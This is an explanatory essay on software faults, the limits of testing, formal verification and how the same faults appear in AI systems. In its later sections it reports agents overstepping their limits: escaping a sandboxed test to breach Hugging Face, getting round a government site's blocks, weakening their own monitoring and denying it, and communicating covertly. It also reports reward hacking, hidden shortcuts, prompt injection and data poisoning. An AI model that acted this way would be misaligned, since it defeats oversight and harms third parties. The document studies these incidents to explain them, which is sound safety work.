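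A company's record doesn't help much either. If its last eight products all met a target of one failure in a billion hours, and nothing else is known about its methods, a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next product a 90% chance of meeting it. The remaining 10% chance of missing it is very high for software that must be this reliable.

Testing is still useful despite the limits described in the two 1993 papers. Butler and Finelli estimate that about 16 months of testing could establish the one-in-a-billion level for a program that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would take at least as long as real use. Many systems also have easier targets. British nuclear guidelines of the time never credited safety software with failing less often than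 once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of 3/T, 30,000 clean tests would support that figure, which would take about three weeks at one test a minute.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap, fast computers let engineers run far longer tests by simulating the hardware. But the simulator and the program that checks the results can both be wrong, and even a billion simulated hours will not reveal an error in the simulator.

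### Whether tests resemble use

All these calculations assume that the tests present the program with the same mix of situations as ordinary use. If a team tests a pump only at adult doses, even a million hours of testing provides no evidence about how it behaves at children's doses.

In several accidents already described, the tests left out the conditions that exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's tests always put a wildcard in the 21st field. Microsoft concentrated its load tests on servers with fewer processor cores, and nobody tested Ariane 5's units on Ariane 5's trajectory. In each case, more of the same tests would have raised confidence without revealing the fault.

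Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, depending on how people used it. Test results also fail to predict reliability under attack, because attackers choose the inputs.

### What a proof establishes

Suppose the pump's program contains this instruction: if the requested dose is greater than the limit, deliver the limit; otherwise, deliver the requested dose. A tester could try a million doses and still not have tried them all. A proof that the pump never delivers more than the limit needs only two cases. If the requested dose is greater than the limit, the pump delivers the limit. Otherwise, it delivers the requested dose, which is no greater than the limit.

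This proof is correct for ordinary numbers, but computers also use NaN, which marks an undefined result. NaN is not greater than anything, so the program would pass it to the motor. A proof based on the computer's actual number format would reveal this mistake, but no such proof would reveal that a pharmacist had entered the limit in milligrams when the program expected micrograms.

Proofs about real programs are too long to check reliably by hand, so researchers write them in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. Specialists use the term "trusted computing base" for anything that could make the conclusion false even though the proof is valid. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides it into three parts: mathematical models of things such as the processor, components that nobody has modelled, and the tools that check the proof.

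### seL4 and its assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that keeps the other programs on a computer apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification describes, for every possible input. They later proved that, in certain versions and if someone has set the system up correctly, one program cannot change another's data without permission. For some processors, they also have a proof that the machine instructions match the C code.

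Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and the verification found another 144.

According to the seL4 project, in more than 15 years of testing and use nobody has found a case where the kernel's verified code, about 10,000 lines, departs from its specification. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account of its product, but the contrast is striking because the same people wrote both kinds of code.

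seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out where faults could remain:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are outside the proof.
- The hardware has to work as the mathematical model describes.
- Devices that can write straight to memory, such as some network cards, must not overwrite the kernel.
- The developers argued by hand, not by machine-checked proof, that they had found all the conditions for the kernel to use its own memory safely.
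- The proof that secrets cannot leak does not cover timing. One program might still learn something about another from how long an operation takes.

Such a list lets reviewers concentrate on a few small pieces of code instead of the whole kernel. The project also runs hundreds of tests for every change. Some cover the unverified parts, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

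### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates code written in a language such as C into instructions for the processor. A mistake in the compiler can turn a correct program into a faulty one, so a proof about the original code may not hold for the compiled program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it does not introduce such faults. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that safety properties proved about the C code therefore hold for the compiled program too.

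Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state CompCert's exact guarantee in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything whose result C leaves undefined, the compiled version has the same observable behaviour as the original. The guarantee would not cover a program that reads past the end of a list, as CrowdStrike's did, because C leaves the result undefined.

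CompCert also depends on Coq (now called Rocq), the proof assistant that checks its proof. On average, researchers have found one critical bug a year in Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that one of these bugs has by accident made Coq accept a false proof. The same mistake would have to pass the checker, go unnoticed by human readers and produce wrong code so rarely that no test caught it.

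In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah published a direct test of whether such a proof makes a difference. They used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and checked whether the compiled versions gave different answers. Over three years they reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including CompCert.

Researchers testing compilers found six wrong translations in a part of CompCert that its proof did not yet cover. Two more problems arose because CompCert's model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number, although the next tool in the chain caught the resulting bad instructions. The researchers found no wrong translations in the verified middle part of CompCert, which rearranges code to make it faster, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. By early 2011, six years of processor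 time spent testing CompCert's latest version had revealed no wrong translations.

Companies now use CompCert where a mistake could be very serious. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes its role in software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Control engineers at a plant draw a diagram of what the system should do, and one program turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that every block and connection in the C version matches the diagram. CompCert compiles the C code only after this check.

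CompCert's one weakness for the reactor software was that it copied blocks of data using instructions from a part of the compiler that nobody had proved correct. The reactor software copies a great many such blocks. Berard and Kreckel describe a replacement that has been proved correct, which makes the program faster and leaves less of the compiler to be trusted without proof.

### Where the bugs were

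*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent even when messages arrive late or a server crashes. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs by reading the code and deliberately damaging network traffic.

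| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one arrived in parts |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out a duplicated request only once |
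| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules by which the servers agree, are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. The proofs had therefore removed the most difficult kind of bug and left comparatively simple ones. Most of these were in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary between the verified program and everything else, where code on one side relied on a false assumption about the other. The researchers built tests for these boundaries that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

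All three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give reliable percentages. But the pattern is the same as for seL4 and CompCert, which different people built with different tools. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. These three cases suggest that such failures are rare in what a proof covers and quite common just outside it.

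### The dispute over whether programs can be proved correct

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that proofs would never do for programs what they do for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, discuss it and use the result, but proofs about programs are so long and dull that hardly anyone would read them. The paper also argued that real programs change constantly, and that their specifications are too complicated for verification to be worth the trouble.

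The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and logic alone cannot establish what a physical process will do.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to De Millo and colleagues in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought they had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. In his view, they had presented a choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected far too much of it. Paulson, who works on verification, also rejects Fetzer's argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He accepts that every assumption behind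 a proof needs attention, "though not necessarily by formal verification", since an engineer can, for instance, test a memory chip.

Proof assistants have largely answered the objection about unread proofs. A computer checks the 200,000 lines of proof behind seL4, so nobody has to read them. People do have to read the specification, which is shorter than the program but still long, so the objection about complicated specifications remains stronger. The objection about change does too, because each new version of a program needs a new proof.

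Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee what a machine will do, and few of today's verifiers disagree. The seL4 project warns that its proof does not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. Fetzer's argument is a good objection to calling a verified system infallible, but proof is still useful for removing bugs, because faulty machines are not the main reason programs fail.

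### Proofs written by AI

The strongest practical objection to verification used to be the labor it required. The work on seL4, including developing new methods and tools, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of C.

AI models can now write much of the proof. Because a proof assistant checks every step by fixed rules, the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof. A model can also easily try again after a hundred failed attempts.

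In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave AI models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where automatic tools do much of the proving, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to spell out more of the argument. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of the tasks were small, but the models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably score higher.

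Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a later, larger example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). With little human guidance, Anthropic's Claude produced a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude also proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

This theorem holds for every possible file, which no amount of testing could show. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Developers need further theorems, or ordinary tests, to show that the program makes files smaller and that other programs can read the results.

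The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later had an AI agent test the new library with large numbers of damaged files. The agent found no memory errors in the verified compression code. It found one in the supporting software that every Lean program depends on, and another fault in the unverified code that opens archive files. Nine years earlier, Fonseca and colleagues had found most of the bugs they reported in the same kinds of places.

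As proofs take less work to produce, developers will be able to verify more of this surrounding code. Proofs can also cover hardware. *Granite* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a processor's design, including what the processor might leak to an attacker. The proof means users no longer have to take the design on trust, but they still rely on about 700 lines that define the processor's correct behaviour, models of the memory and the outside world, and the tool that writes out the finished circuit.

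If every proof about a program is correct, however cheaply an AI produced it, these faults can still cause harm:

| Type of fault | What a proof about the code leaves open |
|---|---|
| Bug | Bugs in any code outside the proof |
| Hardware fault | Wear, manufacturing defects and radiation, even if the proof covers the chip's design |
| Misconfiguration | Settings that break the proof's conditions. seL4 cannot keep two programs apart if someone has given each access to the other's memory |
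| Specification gap | Any difference between the specification and what people need |
| Security compromise | Routes missing from the model, such as timing, and intruders who log in with a stolen password |

Proof can also reduce some configuration errors. The seL4 project has a verified program that sets up access permissions from a written description, so an administrator can no longer make a mistake in carrying out the description but can still write the wrong one.

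Specification gaps are the hardest to reduce in this way. An AI model can draft a specification, point out contradictions in it, and list cases it does not cover, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they need.

### Guaranteed safe AI

An AI model is harder to verify than a kernel. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system with it in mind. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of trained weights rather than from steps that someone designed, and no specification describes what it should do with every possible request.

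In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a way round this that has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right. The proof can also give a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of an unacceptable effect.

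Suppose an AI system adjusts the dose on an infusion pump. The world model describes how quickly patients absorb and break down the drug, and how much those rates vary between patients. The specification requires the amount in the blood to stay below a dangerous level. In one version of the plan, a small program called a gatekeeper lets the AI system change the dose only if there is a proof that the change is safe. Engineers then don't need to understand how the AI system reached its decision, because an unsafe change would have no valid proof.

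The case for this approach starts from the limits of testing. Engineers cannot test a flight control program for 340,000 years, and they likewise cannot establish by testing that a powerful AI system will almost never cause a disaster, especially if the system might behave differently when it recognizes a test. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency found the idea promising enough to put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI.

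Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to symbols, and its practical value depends on how accurately those symbols represent the world. Engineers can model a bridge well, but nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Even a perfect model would require detailed measurements of the particular patient, city or network. Dickson also doubted that progress in AI would remove these obstacles soon.

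Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. If patients break down a drug at widely different rates, the world model can allow for the whole range, and the gatekeeper will approve only doses that are safe for every patient in that range. The wider the range, the more often the gatekeeper will block a useful dose. This reply works for quantities that the modellers know they are unsure about, but not for an effect that they left out, such as a reaction with another drug.

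Littlewood and Strigini suggest assuming conservatively that a system fails whenever an assumption behind its proof is false. Suppose a proof puts the chance of a fatal overdose at less than one in a billion, but experts estimate a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. They can then claim only that the chance of a fatal overdose is below about one in 100. A better proof would hardly change that figure, whereas halving the doubt about the model would almost halve it.

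Later work partly supports each side. AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, which removes one reason to think the programme impractical. Proofs about AI models themselves have advanced more slowly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved minimum accuracy rates for 151 tiny networks, built like language models, that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. The shorter proofs required understanding how each network worked, and small unexplained errors added up to weaken the guarantees. Today's leading models are vastly larger, and no one understands them in comparable detail.

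A gatekeeper avoids that problem by checking only the model's proposals, so its usefulness depends on the task. Doctors can name a dangerous level of a drug, and grid engineers can name a safe range of voltages. For an assistant that writes emails, the specification would have to define a harmful email, and the world model would have to predict what the reader will do with it.

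## The same faults in today's AI systems

A language model runs on ordinary computers and programs, so bugs, worn chips and wrong settings affect it as they affect other software. It also has parts that most software lacks. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and proposes infusion pump settings.

| Part | What it does | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Adjusts the model step by step so that its proposals earn a better score | A programmer reverses a sign, and training favours the worst proposals |
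| Training data | Gives the model examples to learn from, such as past prescriptions | Some of the records list micrograms as milligrams |
| Weights | Hold what the model has learned, as billions of numbers | A defective chip alters some of them during training |
| Instructions | Tell the model its job and its rules, in text that it receives before each request | An administrator pastes in the rules for a children's ward |
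| Tools | Let the model act, for instance by sending a setting to a pump | The assistant can change every pump in the building, not just those on one ward |

Engineers can check a model's training code and instructions line by line, but not its weights, because no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "never exceed the limit". If training has gone wrong, they usually find out from the model's behaviour.

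### How training can go wrong without a crash

A program crashes when it reaches a step it cannot carry out, as CrowdStrike's did when it looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. Training rarely reaches such a step, because its arithmetic works whatever the score measures. If the score is wrong, the model keeps getting better at the wrong task, and the graphs that engineers watch can look normal. Silent data corruption can also alter the weights without any obvious sign.

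A faulty language model usually still writes fluently. Language models first learn to write by predicting enormous amounts of text, and developers later train them to prefer some replies to others. A fault in the later stage can change what a model writes without spoiling its grammar.

An early example comes from OpenAI's paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People rated a language model's continuations of a passage, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their ratings. Training then adjusted the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the text diverged from what the original model would write.

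During a reorganization of the code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Together, the two changes left the penalty discouraging unnatural text as before. Some invented figures show why this mattered:

| Continuation | Reward | Penalty | Intended score (reward minus penalty) | Score if everything is reversed | Score with only the reward reversed |
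|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and fluent | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Obscene and fluent | −5 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gibberish | −5 | 8 | −13 | 13 | −3 |

In OpenAI's case, only the reward was reversed, so obscene but fluent text scored highest. If everything had been reversed, gibberish would have scored highest, and anyone who glanced at the output would have seen that something was broken.

The researchers had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. Because the scoring was reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run, much as Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to stop the line. The reversal was easy to recognize because the result was so extreme. If it had affected only one of a hundred scoring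 rules, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Three faults in serving Claude

The software that runs a trained model for its users can also make it behave differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why many people got worse answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025. The company traced the problem to three overlapping faults in its serving systems:

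1. From August 5, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some people got one poor answer after another. About 30% of those using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go astray.
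2. On August 25, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on some of its servers. The model builds its replies from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens seem likely. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
3. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the program for choosing tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. It had also been hiding a separate bug in the compiler, which could make a fast method of finding the likeliest tokens return completely wrong results.

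The workaround had protected users from a bug nobody knew about, much as the Therac-20's interlocks had. Anthropic calls all three faults bugs, although it also calls the second a misconfiguration.

Anthropic had tested its changes and released them to small groups of users first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

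A stray Thai word in a chat is obvious, but a wrong digit in a dose from the hospital's assistant would look like any other number.

### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

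A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training reinforces either behavior. The penalty was applied to the wrong thing, though it may have been calculated correctly, so "misconfiguration" probably describes the mistake better than "bug".

A count of only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement. As with the Therac-25's false low readings, the fault damaged the means of detecting it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

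### Wrong instructions

Developers can change a model's instructions without retraining it, and the change can take effect at once, like a new setting at Cloudflare. Such changes went wrong twice in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X.

On May 14, Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. xAI then began publishing the instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without a review. Avižienis and colleagues count operators who exceed their rights as intruders, so the change was a security compromise as well as a misconfiguration.

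On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to the software around the model that had restored some old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to extremist posts could be extremist too.

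The July incident combined a misconfiguration with a specification gap. The old instructions should not have been active, and they made no exception for hateful posts. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming something other than the model.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. It exploits a specification gap, because the score leaves out something people wanted. If the hospital rewarded its assistant for every pump alarm that stopped, the assistant could learn to silence alarms instead of dealing with their causes. In a well-known early example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the race.

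OpenAI's 2019 summarization experiments had a less obvious gap. The researchers told raters to penalize summaries that were inaccurate or repetitive, but not those that copied the original. The model trained on the most ratings copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to those written by people, by 96% to 4% for the posts and 84% to 16% for the articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that many raters judged summaries mainly by whether they were copied, because that was quick to check.

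Reward hacking is still common. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, by the blogger thezvi, cites figures for 2026 from the UK's AISI showing that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on 7.8% of the institute's tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and very hard tests may provoke more cheating than everyday work does.

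Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. It did the job its user had requested, but the user had not approved harming another customer to do it.

### Prompt injection and data poisoning

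A language model receives both commands and data as text, whereas an infusion pump doesn't treat a patient's name as a command because its program keeps the two apart. If someone hides the sentence "double the dose" in a referral letter, a hospital's AI assistant may follow it as if it came from a doctor. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker only has to put the sentence somewhere the model will read it.

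In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic reported tests of a version of Claude that operates a web browser. The tests included 123 cases based on 29 kinds of attack. New protections reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

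Some newer models are much harder to fool. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi calls that model's resistance to prompt injection "world class". But attackers can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, perhaps by publishing them on web pages that developers are likely to collect. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested such attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and added documents to the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough for every size of model, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as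 the smallest.

An attacker might therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be very hard for a model that learns from much of the internet. But gibberish is simple to teach, and the experiment does not show whether 250 documents could teach a much larger model something more harmful, such as recommending a wrong dose.

Bad data can also change how a model behaves on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. The reward model then also preferred harmful answers in seven other areas. The researchers did not present this as an attack, but a developer who used such a reward model would have a problem like OpenAI's in 2019, even with no bug in the code.

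Intruders can also attack an AI company's ordinary business systems. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for such research. As with NotPetya, the intruders got in through a supplier. Intruders who reached a company's training data or a model's instructions this way could change how the model behaves.

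### OpenAI's agents in 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

One of the agents broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on June 18 the site blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent got around the blocks. It saw statistics and internal file names that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called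 the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and reported it on September 10, 84 days after the breach happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It sent the report to a public mailbox. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it took time after the discovery to check the facts. The government had not noticed the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

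A much larger incident followed in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents were also meant to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They then got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test, and obtained some private data. OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards it uses for its public models.

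OpenAI let three outside researchers from the organizations METR and Redwood Research examine the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Other cases were smaller. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that one agent uploaded files to the internet so that it could cite them as a web source. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake in an outside company's test and broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target. OpenAI (2026) attributed this and a second such case to the test settings combined with the models'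 growing abilities. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two coding agents had weakened its monitoring during routine work and that one had then denied it.

OpenAI cautioned that the published cases do not show how often agents misbehave (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

### What kind of fault was it?

A misconfiguration explains much of the attack on the website that shared the fictional target's name. As with the misconfigured router in AISI's cyber range, the people who set up the test gave the models access they should not have had. The uploaded files show a clear specification gap. A citation is supposed to point to independent evidence, but the agent's files met the requirement for a web source without providing any.

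The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. Bugs played a part, because the agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in the package store and at Hugging Face. But while bugs made it possible for the agents to get out, they don't explain why the agents tried. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the package store, revoked the agents' credentials and wiped an earlier message board, but the agents were back on the internet the same day.

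The instructions had no obvious gap either. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use one particular vulnerability in the target program and warned that any other method would fail. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task.

The scoring had a gap, because OpenAI's grader checked whether an answer was correct but not how the agent had found it. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. That would be at least 269 of the 898 tasks, yet OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once for all but 198. If both figures are right, the models had found correct answers to at least about 70 tasks by methods that the instructions ruled out.

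Gaps in the scoring during earlier training probably mattered more. OpenAI found that in one training run behind the main model, agents probed and tampered with their surroundings more and more often, and that training reinforced this. In another case, an agent asked to recreate a software package broke into its testing system, copied the original, and earned a high reward. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and so makes it more likely next time.

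Rewards for cheating do not explain everything the agents did. Most already had the correct answers, worked out from code published online, so the attack did not raise their scores. They kept going, some for days, because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but could help the others, which a model that had learned only to raise its own score would not do. OpenAI believes that the secret communication grew out of training in which agents worked in teams, and that training might also explain these experiments.

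The agents also took orders from each other. One had stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorized, but it carried on after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. This resembles prompt injection without an attacker, since the agent took the message as permission even though its sender had no authority to give it.

These findings are the best argument for describing the attack as the model's own conduct. The instructions were clear, the code contained no command to break into anything, and the behaviour came from tendencies in the weights. Even on this view, the incident was a chain of faults of the kind Avižienis and colleagues describe. Gaps in the training rewards left a latent fault in the weights, and an apparently impossible task triggered it. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

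The behaviour depended on the test setup, though "conduct" can suggest that it would be the same anywhere. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The word may also draw attention away from the people involved. OpenAI chose the rewards and ran the test without its usual safeguards, and one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May.

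The Medicare breach seems better described as "the model's own conduct" than as a specification gap, though this is less certain than for Hugging Face because neither the method nor the exact instructions are public. The instructions may not have forbidden the agent to get round a website's blocks, which some people would call a specification gap. But a human researcher would not need that instruction, just as a pump's designers don't need to be told that a thousandfold overdose is wrong.

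### What evidence would decide

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for why its two coding agents weakened the monitoring. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence the company plans to collect, and collecting the same kinds could help with the Medicare case.

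Paired evaluations give a model two versions of a task that differ in one respect. For example, only one version might state that the agent must stop if a website refuses a request. If agents stop only when given this rule, the fault was a gap in the instructions. If they get around the block either way, a learned tendency is the more likely cause.

Resampling means restarting an agent many times from the point just before it misbehaved. If the agent breaks into a system in 900 of 1,000 restarts, the breach was typical of that model in that situation. If it breaks in only twice, the breach was closer to a rare accident, although a company that runs millions of tasks would still see many of them.

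Probes, which measure activity inside the model, could help show whether it represented an action as forbidden when it acted. If it did, a misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

None of these methods would show where a tendency came from. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's grader is better at detecting cheating. If the copy with the better grader rarely broke into anything, the rewards would be the main cause. If both copies did so equally often, the cause would be elsewhere, perhaps in the training for teamwork. This would be very expensive with a leading model, and a smaller model might not behave the same way.

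Agents' written reasoning is easier to obtain but harder to interpret. One OpenAI agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it had repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it found online, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Both passages look like evidence that the agent knew of the problem and went ahead anyway, but written reasoning is not a complete record of what leads to an action. Google's training run showed that a model can take shortcuts that never appear in its reasoning.

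There is also far too much of this text for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. Sol made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

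## Whether advanced AI systems could be free of these faults

Nobody has built a complex AI system and shown it to be free of harmful faults. The following argument concludes that developers cannot count on doing so with more advanced systems either:

1. An advanced AI system depends on code, hardware, settings and a choice of what it should aim for.
2. Each of these has produced harmful faults in complex systems, even when people took great care.
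3. No known method excludes every kind of fault at once.
4. Giving a system more authority, or using it more widely, increases the harm that one fault can do.
5. Therefore nobody can rule out harmful faults in advanced AI systems.

### How well the premises hold up

AI systems depend on code, hardware and settings. They also depend on a stated aim, though this is less obvious because a language model learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than written rules. Developers choose those examples and the score that training rewards, and their choices can leave something out just as a written requirement can.

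Learning also makes faults harder to remove. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that a trained model has no separate parts that engineers can check one by one, and that a few new lines of code cannot make it error-free. They expect safety methods for software to fall short for trained models, just as methods for electromechanical equipment fell short for software.

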